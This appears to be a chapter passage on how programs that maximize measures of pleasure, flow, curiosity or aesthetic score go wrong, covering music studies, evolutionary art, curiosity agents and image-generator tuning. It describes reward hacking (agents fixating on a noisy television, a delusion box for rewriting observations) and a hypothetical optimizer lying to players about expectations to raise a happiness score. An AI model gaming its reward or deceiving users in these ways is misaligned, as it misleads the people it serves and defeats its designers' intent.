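Music can surprise a listener who isn't trying to learn anything. *Uncertainty and Surprise Jointly Predict Musical Pleasure* (2019), by Vincent Cheung and colleagues, used a statistical model trained on 80,000 chords from American hit songs. Before each chord, the model assigns a probability to every possible next chord. The entropy of those probabilities is the listener's *uncertainty*, and the chord that follows has its own surprise, measured in bits.

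*The Science of a Billboard Hit Song* (Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, 2019) reports that researchers removed the melody and lyrics from songs so that people wouldn't be rating their memories of them. Thirty-nine adults then moved a slider to show how pleasant they found each chord in 30 sequences, which produced average ratings for 1,009 chords.

| Chances beforehand | Uncertainty (bits) | Chord that arrives | Surprise (bits) | Pleasure |
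|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chord 90%, another 10% | 0.47 | The likely one | 0.15 | Lower |
| One chord 90%, another 10% | 0.47 | The unlikely one | 3.32 | Higher |
| One chord 30%, fourteen others 5% each | 3.55 | The likeliest one | 1.74 | Higher |
| One chord 30%, fourteen others 5% each | 3.55 | One of the others | 4.32 | Lower |

People liked being surprised when they had felt sure of what was coming, and liked having their best guess confirmed when they had felt unsure. A formula based only on surprise would miss this. On a graph, the ratings form a saddle, and *Pragmatic information of aesthetic appraisal* (2025) points out that a diagonal slice through it gives Berlyne's upside-down U. This might help explain why studies of music disagree. *Surprise, liking and error perception in musical listening* cites a count of 35 studies in which liking only rose or only fell with complexity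 or familiarity, and a set of songs from one side of the saddle could give either result.

Gold, Pearce and colleagues (2023), in *Auditory and reward structures reflect the pleasure of musical expectancies*, found a similar interaction with single-note melodies. Twenty-four people used a joystick to rate 50 excerpts of about 30 seconds each. They preferred excerpts with high uncertainty and low surprise, or with low uncertainty and moderate surprise. Unlike the very surprising chords in Cheung's experiment, very surprising melodies did not get high ratings.

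The interaction also added little to the predictions. Surprise alone accounted for 46.2 percent of the variance in liking, and the full model with uncertainty accounted for 49.6 percent. Both figures include differences in how much each listener generally liked the excerpts. On a scale from −150 to 150, liking fell by about 12 points for each standard deviation of surprise.

The same formula doesn't fit every listener equally well. In *Cognitive and sensory expectations independently shape musical expectancy and pleasure* (Cheung, Harrison and colleagues, 2023), 13 musicians and 12 non-musicians rated how surprising they found the chords. When the model's surprise rose by one standard deviation, the musicians' ratings rose by 0.53 standard deviations and the non-musicians' by 0.32. A program that used the model's surprise would therefore measure musicians' surprise better than non-musicians'.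 In the same study, the sound of a chord, such as how much it resembled the chords just before it, helped to predict pleasure separately from learned expectations.

An optimizer using these results would try to make listeners confident and then surprise them. That can't work indefinitely, because when a listener's probabilities are correct, their average surprise equals their uncertainty. If a song surprises people every time they feel sure, they learn to stop feeling sure. Always confirming an uncertain guess fails too, because the listener becomes certain. A program that never updated its model of the listener would keep repeating the same pattern and giving it a high score even after the audience was bored.

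### A formula for flow

*Flow* is the state of being completely absorbed in an activity. Melnikoff, Carlson and Stillman (2022), in *A computational theory of the subjective experience of flow*, propose that it increases with a quantity called mutual information:

I(M; E) = H(E) − H(E | M)

M is what the person brings about, such as hitting or missing a target, and E is the result they care about, such as winning a prize. H(E) is the uncertainty about E before the person sees M, and H(E | M) is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. Flow should be strongest when people have no idea whether they will succeed until they act, and then know immediately.

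Melnikoff and colleagues tested this with a game in which players try to press a key before a tile disappears. Hitting the tile changes the chance of winning ten cents.

| Chance of hitting the tile | Chance of a prize after a hit | Chance of a prize after a miss | I(M; E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0% | 1 bit |
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 50% | 60% | 40% | 0.03 bits |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 0.72 bits |

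In two experiments, with 365 and 249 people, flow rose with mutual information. A flexible curve fitted to the ratings gave estimates of flow that had a correlation of 0.88 with the formula across versions of the game. Differences in players' expected winnings did not explain this effect.

A third experiment, with 244 people, separated mutual information from other explanations. A miss cost nothing in one game, always cost two cents in another, and cost two cents half the time in a third. The third game therefore had an extra possible result, which raised the mutual information from 1 bit to 1.5. People reported the most flow in this game. The size of the rewards doesn't predict that, since the game without penalties paid better.

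Among 941 people, flow rose with mutual information for those who played the tile game but not for those who watched it. In the last experiment, 397 people played Rock, Paper, Scissors, which has 1.58 bits of mutual information, and Odds vs. Evens, which has 1 bit. They rated Rock, Paper, Scissors 0.59 higher for both flow and enjoyment, with standard errors under 0.1. But the two games differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the penalty experiment.

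The results for enjoyment are less consistent. In the second experiment, mutual information had no significant effect on enjoyment ratings, although people tended to want to replay the game with more of it. In the penalty experiment, people enjoyed the third game about as much as the one without penalties.

This formula appeals to designers because a program can estimate it from a game's rules without asking anyone, but the games that maximize it are less appealing. Melnikoff and colleagues use slot machines as an example of high mutual information, because the symbols remove all uncertainty about the payout. Adding symbols raises the score, and a machine with 1,024 equally likely symbols, each with its own payout, has 10 bits, far beyond the range that the experiments covered. The score would be the same if every payout were a loss, because the formula ignores how good or bad the results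 are. Even the skill in the tile game was an illusion, because some tiles disappeared after a quarter of a second, which is too fast for almost anyone, and the others stayed long enough for almost everyone.

### The happiness equation

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, studied pleasure more directly. Twenty-six people in a brain scanner made 150 choices between a certain amount of money and a gamble. After every two or three choices, they moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The following equation described the answers best:

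happiness = w₀ + w₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

The sums run over every trial j up to the present trial t.

- **CR** is the reward when the person chose the certain amount.
- **EV** is the expected value of a gamble, meaning its average payout.
- **RPE** is the *reward prediction error*, the actual payout minus the expected value.
- **w₀** is the person's baseline, and the other weights show how strongly each kind of event affects them.
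- **γ** is a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. It averaged 0.61, so an event's effect shrinks by 39 percent with each trial.

Suppose someone receives a guaranteed £1 on each of ten trials, and each pound initially adds 10 points of happiness. After the second trial the total is 10 + 6.1 = 16.1 points, because the first pound's effect has fallen to 6.1 points.

| Trial | Money received so far | Happiness above baseline |
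|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 | 10.0 |
| 2 | £2 | 16.1 |
| 3 | £3 | 19.8 |
| 5 | £5 | 23.5 |
| 10 | £10 | 25.5 |
| 15, after five trials with nothing | £10 | 2.2 |

Between the fifth trial and the tenth, the person's winnings double but their happiness rises by only 2 points. Even if the rewards continued forever, it would never rise more than 25.6 points above the baseline. Five trials after the rewards stop, the person's happiness has fallen almost back to the baseline, although they still have all the money.

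The experiment showed the same separation. On average, people's money grew from £20 to £28.51, while their happiness went from 60 to 54, a change that could be due to chance. A bank balance would therefore be a poor measure of how someone feels. But each pound in the example adds the same 25.6 points to the total over several trials, so a program that maximized Edgeworth's sum would still keep giving people money.

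The equation explained an average of 47 percent of the variance in each person's ratings when its weights were fitted to that person. Rutledge and colleagues repeated the test with 18,420 people who played a shorter version on their phones. They divided these players into 92 groups, and all three weights were positive in every group. When the team used weights from the scanner experiment to predict other people's ratings, the equation typically explained a little over 23 percent of the variance.

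*Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (2021), an independent replication with a preregistered analysis plan, confirmed most of the results. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* (2026) added a term for gradual drift in mood. Its equation explained 64 to 69 percent of the variance in three datasets and 47 percent in a clinical one. Prediction errors again had a larger weight than expectations.

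Other people's rewards also affect happiness. In *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues, 2016), unequal results lowered average happiness even when the participant got more. *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* (2026) reports two studies in which a partner's reward on the current trial explained 5 and 6 percent of the variance in happiness, compared with 16 and 20 percent for the participant's own. The original equation leaves out other people's rewards, so a machine maximizing it would not take them into account.

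A program that maximized this formula would have a reason to lie to the player about what to expect. Suppose a gamble pays £2, and the formula multiplies the player's expectation by 5 and the prediction error (the payout minus the expectation) by 8. If the player expected £1, the gamble adds 5 × 1 + 8 × 1 = 13 points. If the program had convinced the player to expect only 20 pence, the gamble adds 5 × 0.2 + 8 × 1.8 = 15.4 points.

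Promising too much can also make players happier, provided they never learn the result. In another experiment, with 21 people, the screen sometimes showed only that a gamble's outcome had been added to the total, not what the outcome was. A higher expected value still made people happier. Taken literally, the equation favors a program that offers gambles with high expected values and never reveals the results. Players would presumably stop believing the program, but the equation doesn't account for trust.

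### Winning and learning

In those gambles, players knew the odds, so they had nothing to learn. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, asked 75 people to bet on races between two cars. Players could see how many points a winning bet on each car would earn, but had to work out which car won more often. In one version, the same car won 80 percent of the time throughout, while in the other, the car more likely to win changed every 20 races.

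This design separates two kinds of prediction error. The first is the difference between the number of points and the number expected. The second is the difference between the result, counted as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the player's estimated chance of winning. Only the second helps to identify the faster car. If a player thinks a car has an 80 percent chance of winning, a win gives an error of 0.2 and a loss gives −0.8.

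| What the equation uses to predict happiness | Variance explained, same car better throughout | Variance explained, better car changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning, and errors about winning | 58% | 62% |
| Expected points, and errors about points | 43% | 48% |
| Only wins and losses | 57% | 63% |

The number of points affected people's choices. When the less reliable car had a higher expected payout, they picked it 61 percent of the time in the first version and 76 percent in the second. But their happiness afterward depended mostly on whether they won, and the number of points explained little of it. In the first version, average happiness was 64 after a win and 35 after a loss.

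The title says that happiness depends on learning, but the last row of the table is a reason for caution. An equation that counts only recent wins and losses does almost as well in the first version and slightly better in the second. Blain and Rutledge found some evidence in the first version that players' expectations also mattered, but the correlation was only −0.06. The contrast between choices and feelings is much better supported than the claim about learning.

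A program that based its objective on these players' choices would offer bigger prizes, while one that used their happiness ratings would offer more frequent wins, even if each was worth only one point. But the players were betting for points, and people might react differently to life-changing prizes.

### Wanting and liking

The brain processes behind choices and feelings can also be separate. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge argues that dopamine, one of the brain's chemical messengers, mainly produces *wanting*, the pull toward a reward, and that *liking*, the pleasure of having it, depends on other systems. His view differs from the common belief that dopamine is the chemical of pleasure.

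Rats can't report how much pleasure they feel, so Berridge and colleagues studied their faces. Rats, apes and human babies lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter. The researchers destroyed almost all the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains. These rats stopped eating and would have starved without a feeding tube, but they still licked their lips normally when someone put sugar water in their mouths. Mice with a mutation that raised their dopamine went after sweet food more eagerly than other mice, but showed no more pleasure when they tasted it.

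Liking has its own sensitive spots. One, about a millimeter across, is in the *nucleus accumbens*, a small region deep in the brain. Opioid drugs increased the lip-licking when the researchers injected them there. The same drugs made rats eat more when injected elsewhere in the region, but the rats didn't seem to enjoy the food more. In a later experiment, the researchers stimulated part of the amygdala whenever a rat came near a rod that gave electric shocks, and the rats kept going back to touch the rod.

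A record of those rats' choices would suggest that they loved the rod. Any program that learns from what people click on, buy or return to has the same problem, because it may become very good at making people want things, whether or not they enjoy them. The man with amnesia and two toasters showed that choices can fail to reflect pleasure when someone has forgotten the past, and Berridge's rats show that this can happen even when the animal has just felt the shock.

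Wanting and enjoyment may be less clearly separate in people. Blain and Rutledge describe an earlier experiment in which a drug that raised dopamine made people about as happy with small rewards as with larger ones. If dopamine affected only wanting, the drug should not have changed how happy people said they were.

Activity in the nucleus accumbens is also not a reliable measure of pleasure. In Cheung's experiment with chords, activity there followed uncertainty but not the combination of uncertainty and surprise that predicted pleasure. Stefan Koelsch, the senior author, told the Max Planck Institute that the region "might not be driving the experience of pleasure per se." Gold and colleagues looked at a slightly larger area around it and found no reliable link between activity there and how much a listener liked one melody compared with another. A program that maximized activity in this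 region might produce suspense, craving or something else instead of pleasure.

### Asking afterward

If choices and scans are unreliable, a program could ask people afterwards how an experience was. The cold-water and colonoscopy experiments showed that this method is weak for pain, because people judged an episode mainly by its worst moment and its end (the *peak-end effect*).

If people remember pleasure in the same way, a program that maximizes remembered enjoyment can easily exploit this. Suppose it chooses ten songs for an evening, and the listener's pleasure in each can range from 0 to 10.

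| Evening | Pleasure in each song | Total | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently good | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 80 | 8 |
| Mostly filler | 2, 2, 2, 2, 10, 2, 2, 2, 2, 8 | 34 | 9 |

The second evening gives less than half as much pleasure but would get the better review.

Asking how people feel right now avoids the problem only if the program asks often. In the happiness equation, the last five rewards in a long series of equal rewards account for 92 percent of the effect. A program that asked only once, at the end, would therefore save its rewards for the last few minutes. Rutledge and colleagues asked every two or three trials, which works for gambling but would ruin a film or a conversation. Flow is especially hard to measure this way, because stopping to rate one's absorption interrupts it. Melnikoff and colleagues asked their players after each game, so their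 formula predicts what people remember about flow.

Remembered pleasure and pain can still be the right target when the aim is to influence what people do next. In the colonoscopy trial, patients whose examination was extended to give it a gentler ending were somewhat more likely to come back for another one over the following years. Because the test can detect cancer early, the higher return rate may well justify an extra minute of discomfort.

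## Programs that maximize hand-written measures

In theory, maximizing the formulas in the earlier sections produces blank sheets, static or the same average song forever. Programmers have also tested formulas like these, mostly in work on pictures and on curiosity.

### Breeding pictures

*Evolutionary art* borrows its method from animal breeding. A program starts with a population of random formulas, each of which draws a picture by calculating a brightness or color for every point from its coordinates, x and y. For example, sin(x) draws soft vertical stripes, and sin(x) × sin(y) draws a grid of blobs. The program then repeats three steps:

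1. It scores every picture.
2. It chooses high-scoring formulas as parents.
3. It makes new formulas by swapping parts between two parents or changing a part at random. Replacing y with x + y, for instance, slants the grid of blobs.

In many systems a person scores by clicking on favorites, which gets tiring after a few dozen rounds. According to den Heijer, in *Evolving Art using Measures for Symmetry, Compositional Balance and Liveliness* (2012), the first attempt to replace the person came in 1994, when Shumeet Baluja and colleagues used a neural network to do the scoring. They were not satisfied with the results. Later researchers mostly wrote the measure by hand.

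### A style for every measure

In *Comparing aesthetic measures for evolutionary art* (2010), the computer scientists Eelco den Heijer and A. E. Eiben bred pictures with four measures and kept everything else the same. Each measure produced pictures in its own recognizable style.

| Measure | What earns a high score | Typical pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Machado and Cardoso's ratio | Visual complexity that is easy to process | Simple shapes, often in primary colors, like 1960s pop art |
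| Bell curve | Changes of color whose sizes follow a bell curve, as in many paintings | Abstract, like the surface textures in computer graphics |
| Fractal dimension | A value near 1.35, which people preferred in an earlier study | Patterns built from well-known fractals |
| Average of the three | A good score on all of them | Much like the bell-curve pictures |

The average resembled the bell curve because bell-curve scores were around 0.5 and the other two were around 0.2, which gave the bell curve the most influence on the total.

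Den Heijer and Eiben then scored the 50 best pictures from each experiment with the other measures.

| Pictures bred for | Score on Machado and Cardoso's ratio | Score on bell curve | Score on fractal dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machado and Cardoso's ratio | 0.096 | 0.246 | 0 |
| Bell curve | 0.035 | 0.562 | 0 |
| Fractal dimension | 0.030 | 0.061 | 0.136 |
| Average of the three | 0.049 | 0.194 | 0 |

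In each column, the highest number belongs to the pictures bred for that measure. All 150 pictures from the other experiments scored zero on fractal dimension, which suggests that the three formulas do not track a single quality called beauty. (The published formula would give at least 0.35 to any picture with a fractal dimension between 1 and 2, so the program apparently used a stricter one.) Den Heijer and Eiben concluded that fractal dimension was too narrow to serve as a universal measure. According to *Evolutionary Image Transition and Painting Using Random Walks* (2020), their later, longer paper, *Investigating aesthetic measures for unsupervised evolutionary art* (2014), used correlations between scores to find which measures produce pictures that also do well on the others.

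The 2010 experiment provides less evidence about what each formula's highest-scoring picture looks like, because each run lasted only ten generations of 200 pictures. Den Heijer and Eiben described their goal as exploration rather than optimization. The searches were so short that pictures bred for the average scored lower on that average (0.081) than pictures bred for the bell curve alone (0.199).

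The researchers also chose the published pictures by hand, nine for each measure. Some runs had ended with five nearly identical pictures, and in earlier trials the population had usually converged on one or two successful pictures and their close relatives. This shrinking of a program's output to a few similar things is called *diversity collapse*. Choosing by hand gave readers a better idea of each measure's range, but it hid the collapse, and the final result partly reflects a person's taste.

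### Adding terms to fix the results

In the 2012 paper, den Heijer measured symmetry by counting how many pixels roughly matched the brightness of their mirror images. A plain gray sheet gets a perfect score, and den Heijer expected this measure alone to produce mostly monotonous pictures. To avoid this, den Heijer multiplied symmetry by the entropy of the picture's brightness values, which is zero for a gray sheet.

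The pictures were now lively but almost perfectly symmetrical, which people often find boring in art. Den Heijer therefore changed the formula again so that it gave its highest scores to pictures with 80 percent symmetry. That figure came from trying several values and choosing one that looked agreeable, without testing it on other people.

Two further measures had similar problems:

- **Balance** compared the colors on the left and right of the picture. Many of the results were simply symmetrical, since a symmetrical picture is always balanced. Den Heijer suggested a penalty for too much symmetry.
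- **Contrast** had produced large black areas when den Heijer and Eiben used it alone. Adding entropy and symmetry gave brighter pictures, some of which resembled Islamic tile patterns.

These repairs improved the pictures. But someone had to look at each set of results, notice what was wrong and write a new term, so much of the taste came from the programmer. The repaired formula still has a degenerate optimum that den Heijer's search did not reach. Symmetry and entropy are both at their maximum when the left half of a picture is static in which every brightness is equally common and the right half is its mirror image.

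The search may have missed mirrored static because short formulas made of sines, maximums and smooth textures tend to draw orderly pictures. A limited set of drawing tools can keep a search from finding the pictures that a bad measure scores highest.

### The search that found static

*Modelling the underlying principles of human aesthetic preference in evolutionary art* (Ekárt, Joó and colleagues, 2012) tested whether a program could learn a person's taste from pictures they had bred and then continue in it. The drawing tools included static. In each round, the person picked the best two of 16 gray-scale pictures. After at least 25 rounds, the program worked out which two of four measures best fitted that person's choices. It then bred new pictures by itself, using those two measures, and the person rated the winner on a five-point scale. The study covered 137 people and 498 sessions.

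People's choices seemed to follow the measures. In the four sessions the paper analyzes closely, the best pair of measures fitted the choices in more than 79 percent of rounds. But the test was lenient. A choice failed only if a picture chosen in the previous round was at least as good on both measures and better on one. If the two measures were unrelated, a picture chosen at random would pass against any one earlier picture three times in four. The program also tried six pairs of measures for each person and kept the pair that fitted best.

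An earlier paper by the same group, *Modelling human preference in evolutionary art* (Ekárt, Sharma and Chalakov, 2011), concluded that a combination of measures models people's preferences "suitably well." It was based on only four people, who differed from one another. Machado and Cardoso's score rose over the rounds when computer scientists were choosing, but showed no clear trend when graphic designers were.

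When the program took over, it rarely produced anything people liked, mainly because of static, one of the 16 basic patterns available to every formula. Static scored highest of the 16 on three of the four measures (tied on one of them) and fourth-highest on the other. One measure, for example, compares the entropy of each quarter of a picture with the entropy of the whole. In static they are equal, which gives a score of 1.

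Static appeared in 40 of the pictures that people submitted as their best, but 320 times in the pictures the program bred. It dominated 64.5 percent of the pictures people disliked.

This is the same problem as the red square in the invented table of photographs. People had always avoided the noisy pictures, and their other choices fitted the measures, so the problem didn't show in the record of their choices. When the program searched for the highest scores, it found the pictures people had avoided.

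Ekárt and colleagues removed static from the list of patterns and ran 24 more sessions. Ratings now averaged about 3.1 out of 5, and only one person liked the result a lot. So static explained the worst failures, but even without it the measures weren't a good guide to what people liked. In one of the original sessions, the program's picture scored higher than the person's own favorite on both chosen measures, but the person disliked it.

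### Curiosity as the only reward

A program that breeds pictures searches for an object with a high score, while an agent with a curiosity formula looks for high-scoring experiences, so it can raise its score by going somewhere else.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested a modern version of Schmidhuber's 1990 rule in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. A neural network predicted a simplified form of what the agent would see next, and the agent's reward was the size of the prediction error. The agents received no points for doing well and no signal that a game had ended.

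The curious agents often played well anyway. In 75 percent of the Atari games, agents using one way of simplifying the screen outscored a player pressing buttons at random. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, each hit leaves a more complicated pattern that is harder to predict. Losing the last life brings back the original wall, which the agent has seen many times, so the agent learned to stay alive. Another agent got through 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. When two curious agents played Pong against each other, the rallies eventually became long enough to break the software running the game.

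In a few games the agents did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity worked in the others because designers build games so that exploring leads to progress. If so, the formula worked partly because the designers had already made some of the decisions about what was worth seeing.

### The noisy television

Burda and colleagues also tested what happens when something unpredictable isn't worth seeing. They built a maze of nine rooms with a reward in the farthest one. An agent without curiosity never found the reward, while one with curiosity usually learned to reach it every time.

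They then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, but in long runs the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently.

The agent's errors in front of the television never shrink, as with static under Schmidhuber's 1990 rule, and they are the largest it can find. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) calls watching the television reward hacking, which means collecting the reward without doing what the designer wanted. Even an agent with a perfect model of the television would keep collecting reward, because its average surprise would equal the entropy of the channels.

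One remedy in *BAMDP Shaping* is to reward changes in the error instead of the error itself. The agent gains reward when it turns to the television and loses about as much when it turns away. The same cancellation made it pointless to set a house on fire in order to put it out.

### What it costs to ignore noise

Researchers have tried several other remedies. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reviews some of them:

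- **Ignoring what the agent can't control.** The predictor considers only features of the scene that depend on the agent's actions. A remote control defeats this, because the agent's own action now causes the noise.
- **Counting visits.** The agent earns more for situations it has rarely met. This reliably avoided noisy televisions in simple grid worlds, but it is impractical when almost every view is unique. Herrmann and Schmidhuber add that such an agent ends up visiting everything equally often, and then its learning stagnates.
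- **Subtracting the noise.** A network estimates how unpredictable each situation is, and the agent earns only for errors beyond that.

Schmidhuber's 1991 solution was to reward learning progress. Hou, An and Du built a new version in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025). One network predicts what the agent will see next. A second network estimates how large the first one's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is the estimated old error minus the actual new error, both on a logarithmic scale. On static, the two should be equal on average, so the agent gets no reward on average.

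They compared methods on a standard problem in which a car explores the slopes of a valley. In the noisy version, one of the agent's actions replaced its view with random numbers. The table gives the share of possible positions and speeds that each agent visited.

| What the agent earns a reward for | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Errors about things it can control | 90.9% | 12.8% |
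| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Observations far from those it remembers | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Errors after subtracting the noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |

Learning progress lost the least when noise was added, but three of the other methods explored more without it. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain, because there were only five runs and its results varied by about 15 points. Disagreement has a different drawback, which is that the computer has to train several predictors instead of one.

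Some methods take longer than others to stop rewarding noise. In a test with pictures of handwritten digits, the learning-progress reward fell to zero for both predictable and random pictures after about 150 steps. The method that subtracts the noise took about 400 steps, and until then it gave higher rewards for the random pictures. The method that rewarded distance from remembered observations gave higher rewards for the random pictures throughout the test.

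Hou and colleagues found similar differences in Atari games when they added a button that replaced the screen with a random photograph. The method that had done best in ordinary Space Invaders lost its entire score, while the learning-progress method lost 3.9 percent of its score. The learning-progress method had the best results in four of the six comparisons.

### Agents with no reason to fool themselves

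A more capable agent might interfere with its own sensors. In 2011, the computer scientists Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a *delusion box*, a device between an agent and the world that lets the agent rewrite everything it observes. An agent that maximizes a reward signal would use the box to set the signal to its maximum. An agent rewarded for correct predictions could use it to show itself the same easily predicted picture forever.

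Ring and Orseau compared these with a *knowledge-seeking agent*, whose only goal is to find out which of all possible worlds it lives in. Inside the box, this agent would see only what it had arranged to see, which it could already predict. It would learn nothing about the world, so it would have no reason to stay.

Orseau's first version of this agent assumed that the world contains no chance. It would be drawn to static, because every random dot rules out half of the worlds it still considers possible. In 2013, Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter added worlds that contain chance to the list of possible worlds, and used information gain as the objective. They proved that the new agent doesn't treat noise as information.

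These ideal agents weigh every world a computer could simulate, so nobody can build one exactly. They also don't favor knowledge that people would care about.

### Asking a language model what is interesting

Some things are easy to learn but not worth learning, such as the endless families of cartoon monsters that an optimizer would invent to maximize people's learning progress. A measure that avoids static can still reward these. In 2023, Jenny Zhang and colleagues proposed OMNI ("open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness"), which doesn't rely on a hand-written formula to distinguish what is worth learning from what is merely easy to learn.

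Their argument starts from an agent that can choose among an unlimited number of tasks. Learning progress rules out tasks that are too easy or too hard, but it leaves countless minor variations on what the agent can already do. Nobody has managed to write down what makes a task interesting as well as learnable. But people constantly write about what they find interesting or boring, and language models learn from an enormous amount of that writing. OMNI therefore uses a language model as the judge, in three steps:

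1. It measures the agent's learning progress on each task.
2. It gives the language model a list of tasks the agent already does well and asks which of the others would be interesting.
3. It trains the agent mainly on tasks that pass both tests.

In simulated worlds, including a simple two-dimensional game modeled on Minecraft, agents trained this way learned more than agents whose tasks were chosen at random or by learning progress alone. In the game, though, the researchers had decided in advance which tasks counted as interesting, so the result there partly shows that the language model's judgments matched theirs.

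A 2024 successor, OMNI-EPIC, removed the fixed list of tasks. A language model writes the code for each new task, such as an obstacle course for a simulated robot, and a test of whether the robot has succeeded. In a separate step, a model checks whether the task is interestingly different from the most similar earlier ones.

The same idea has since reached evolutionary art. In *Evolution & Foundation* (2026), an AI model trained on images and text helps breed complex three-dimensional forms, usually by choosing between two at a time. No formula scores the forms, because a breeder only needs to know which of two to keep. The project also presents the model's written reasons as part of the artwork. It contrasts its approach with earlier work by Kumar and colleagues, who used numerical scores from such a model to search for interesting patterns in simulations of artificial life.

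Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that OMNI works in practice but doubt how far it will generalize. In their view, it selects what a person would want to learn next, which may not be what would teach a machine the most. A language model also has no special access to the limits of its own knowledge, so it has to judge from the outside whether something would teach it anything. They are least confident about subjects people have not yet explored, where a model trained on human writing may not be able to tell a promising direction from a dead end.

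These doubts matter most for machines designed to improve themselves. If the aim is to interest people, imitating human judgment is an advantage, and the greater risk is that the model's judgment is only a proxy for what interests them. OMNI is unlikely to exploit errors in that proxy much, since it uses the model only to choose which tasks on a list are worth trying. A program that rewrote one task thousands of times, keeping whichever version the model rated highest, would also favor versions that the model rated too highly.

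## Image generators trained to please

Programs that bred pictures using hand-written measures of beauty often produced static. A designer might hope to avoid this by using a scorer trained on many human judgments. Researchers now routinely tune image generators to raise such scores, and their experiments are the most direct large-scale test of what happens when a machine maximizes an estimate of people's taste.

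### How a learned scorer works

The LAION aesthetic predictor, which the developer Christoph Schuhmann released in 2022, gives a picture a score from roughly 1 to 10. It is a small network trained to predict people's ratings from the output of CLIP, a larger network that relates pictures to text. Its only input is the picture, so the score doesn't measure whether the picture shows what the user asked for.

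Other scorers also take the prompt, the text from which the generator made the picture. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, use one called HPS-v2.1, which is a version of CLIP adjusted to fit human preferences. It works in four steps:

1. People compare pictures made from the same prompt and choose the ones they prefer.
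2. One part of the network turns the prompt into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. Another part turns each picture into an arrow of the same kind.
3. Training adjusts the network so that the arrow of a preferred picture points more nearly in the same direction as the prompt's arrow.
4. The score of a new picture is the cosine of the angle between its arrow and the prompt's.

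Pictures from FLUX.1-dev, a large open image generator, averaged 0.310 on this score, an angle of about 72 degrees. One tuning method raised the average to 0.367, or about 68.5 degrees. A picture gets the same score whoever is looking at it, so the score can't reflect the private part of taste, which accounts for most of people's taste in abstract art.

### Tuning the generator

A *diffusion model* starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture is left. At each step, a neural network uses the prompt to predict what to remove. Different starting noise leads to a different picture.

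He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, describe a common way to tune such a model:

1. The model draws a group of pictures, for example 24, from the same prompt.
2. The scorer rates each finished picture.
3. The program subtracts the group's average score from each picture's score and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the picture's *advantage*.
4. It adjusts the network so that the steps leading to pictures with a positive advantage become more likely, and the others less likely.

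Suppose four pictures score 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.35. The average is 0.32, and the advantages are about −1.1, −0.5, 0 and 1.6. If the scores were a hundred times closer together, the advantages would be the same, so the model would learn just as much from differences that are probably meaningless. In a study by He and colleagues, leaving out the division somewhat reduced the damage from tuning.

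Researchers still often use two methods from 2023 as points of comparison. DDPO, by Kevin Black and colleagues, learns only from the scores of finished pictures. DRaFT, by Kevin Clark and colleagues, calculates how small changes to the picture would change its score, then works backward through the drawing steps to adjust the model. DRaFT learns faster, but it also pushes the model toward any change that raises the score only because of a flaw in the scorer.

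### Losing the prompt and the variety

In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) distinguish semantic collapse, in which the pictures stop showing recognizable content, from diversity collapse, in which they all start to look alike.

Both appear in the experiments in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open generator, to raise the LAION score on 40 simple prompts about animals. They used ImageReward, another learned scorer, to check how well the images matched the prompts. They measured variety with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look, and averaged the results over many pairs.

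DRaFT raised the average LAION score from 5.40 to 7.22, while ImageReward fell from 0.90 to 0.19 and LPIPS from 0.65 to 0.46. DDPO reached a LAION score of 6.83, with an ImageReward of 0.27 and an LPIPS of 0.48. The ImageReward figures varied widely between the three runs of each method. They also come from the last version saved before each model broke down, so they show only the start of the failure.

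A scorer that takes the prompt into account does not prevent this. Chen and colleagues tuned FLUX to raise its HPS-v2.1 score, then tested it with 3,200 prompts that asked for variety. Some described faces that differed in age, ethnic group and features. Others asked for one of 27 painting styles, a certain number of objects, or a particular kind of light or color.

| Model | HPS-v2.1 | Similarity of faces (lower is better) | Range of art styles | Variety of layout | Variety of light and color |
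|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX, untuned | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| Tuned with DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Tuned with Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |

DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO are versions of the group method described above. Flow-GRPO reached the highest score but lost about three quarters of the range of art styles. Models tuned with either method drew nearly identical faces for prompts describing different people, and did not follow requests for dim lighting or black and white. They also became worse at drawing the right objects in the right number, color and position. On GenEval, an automated test of this, FLUX's score fell from 0.663 to 0.517 after tuning with Flow-GRPO.

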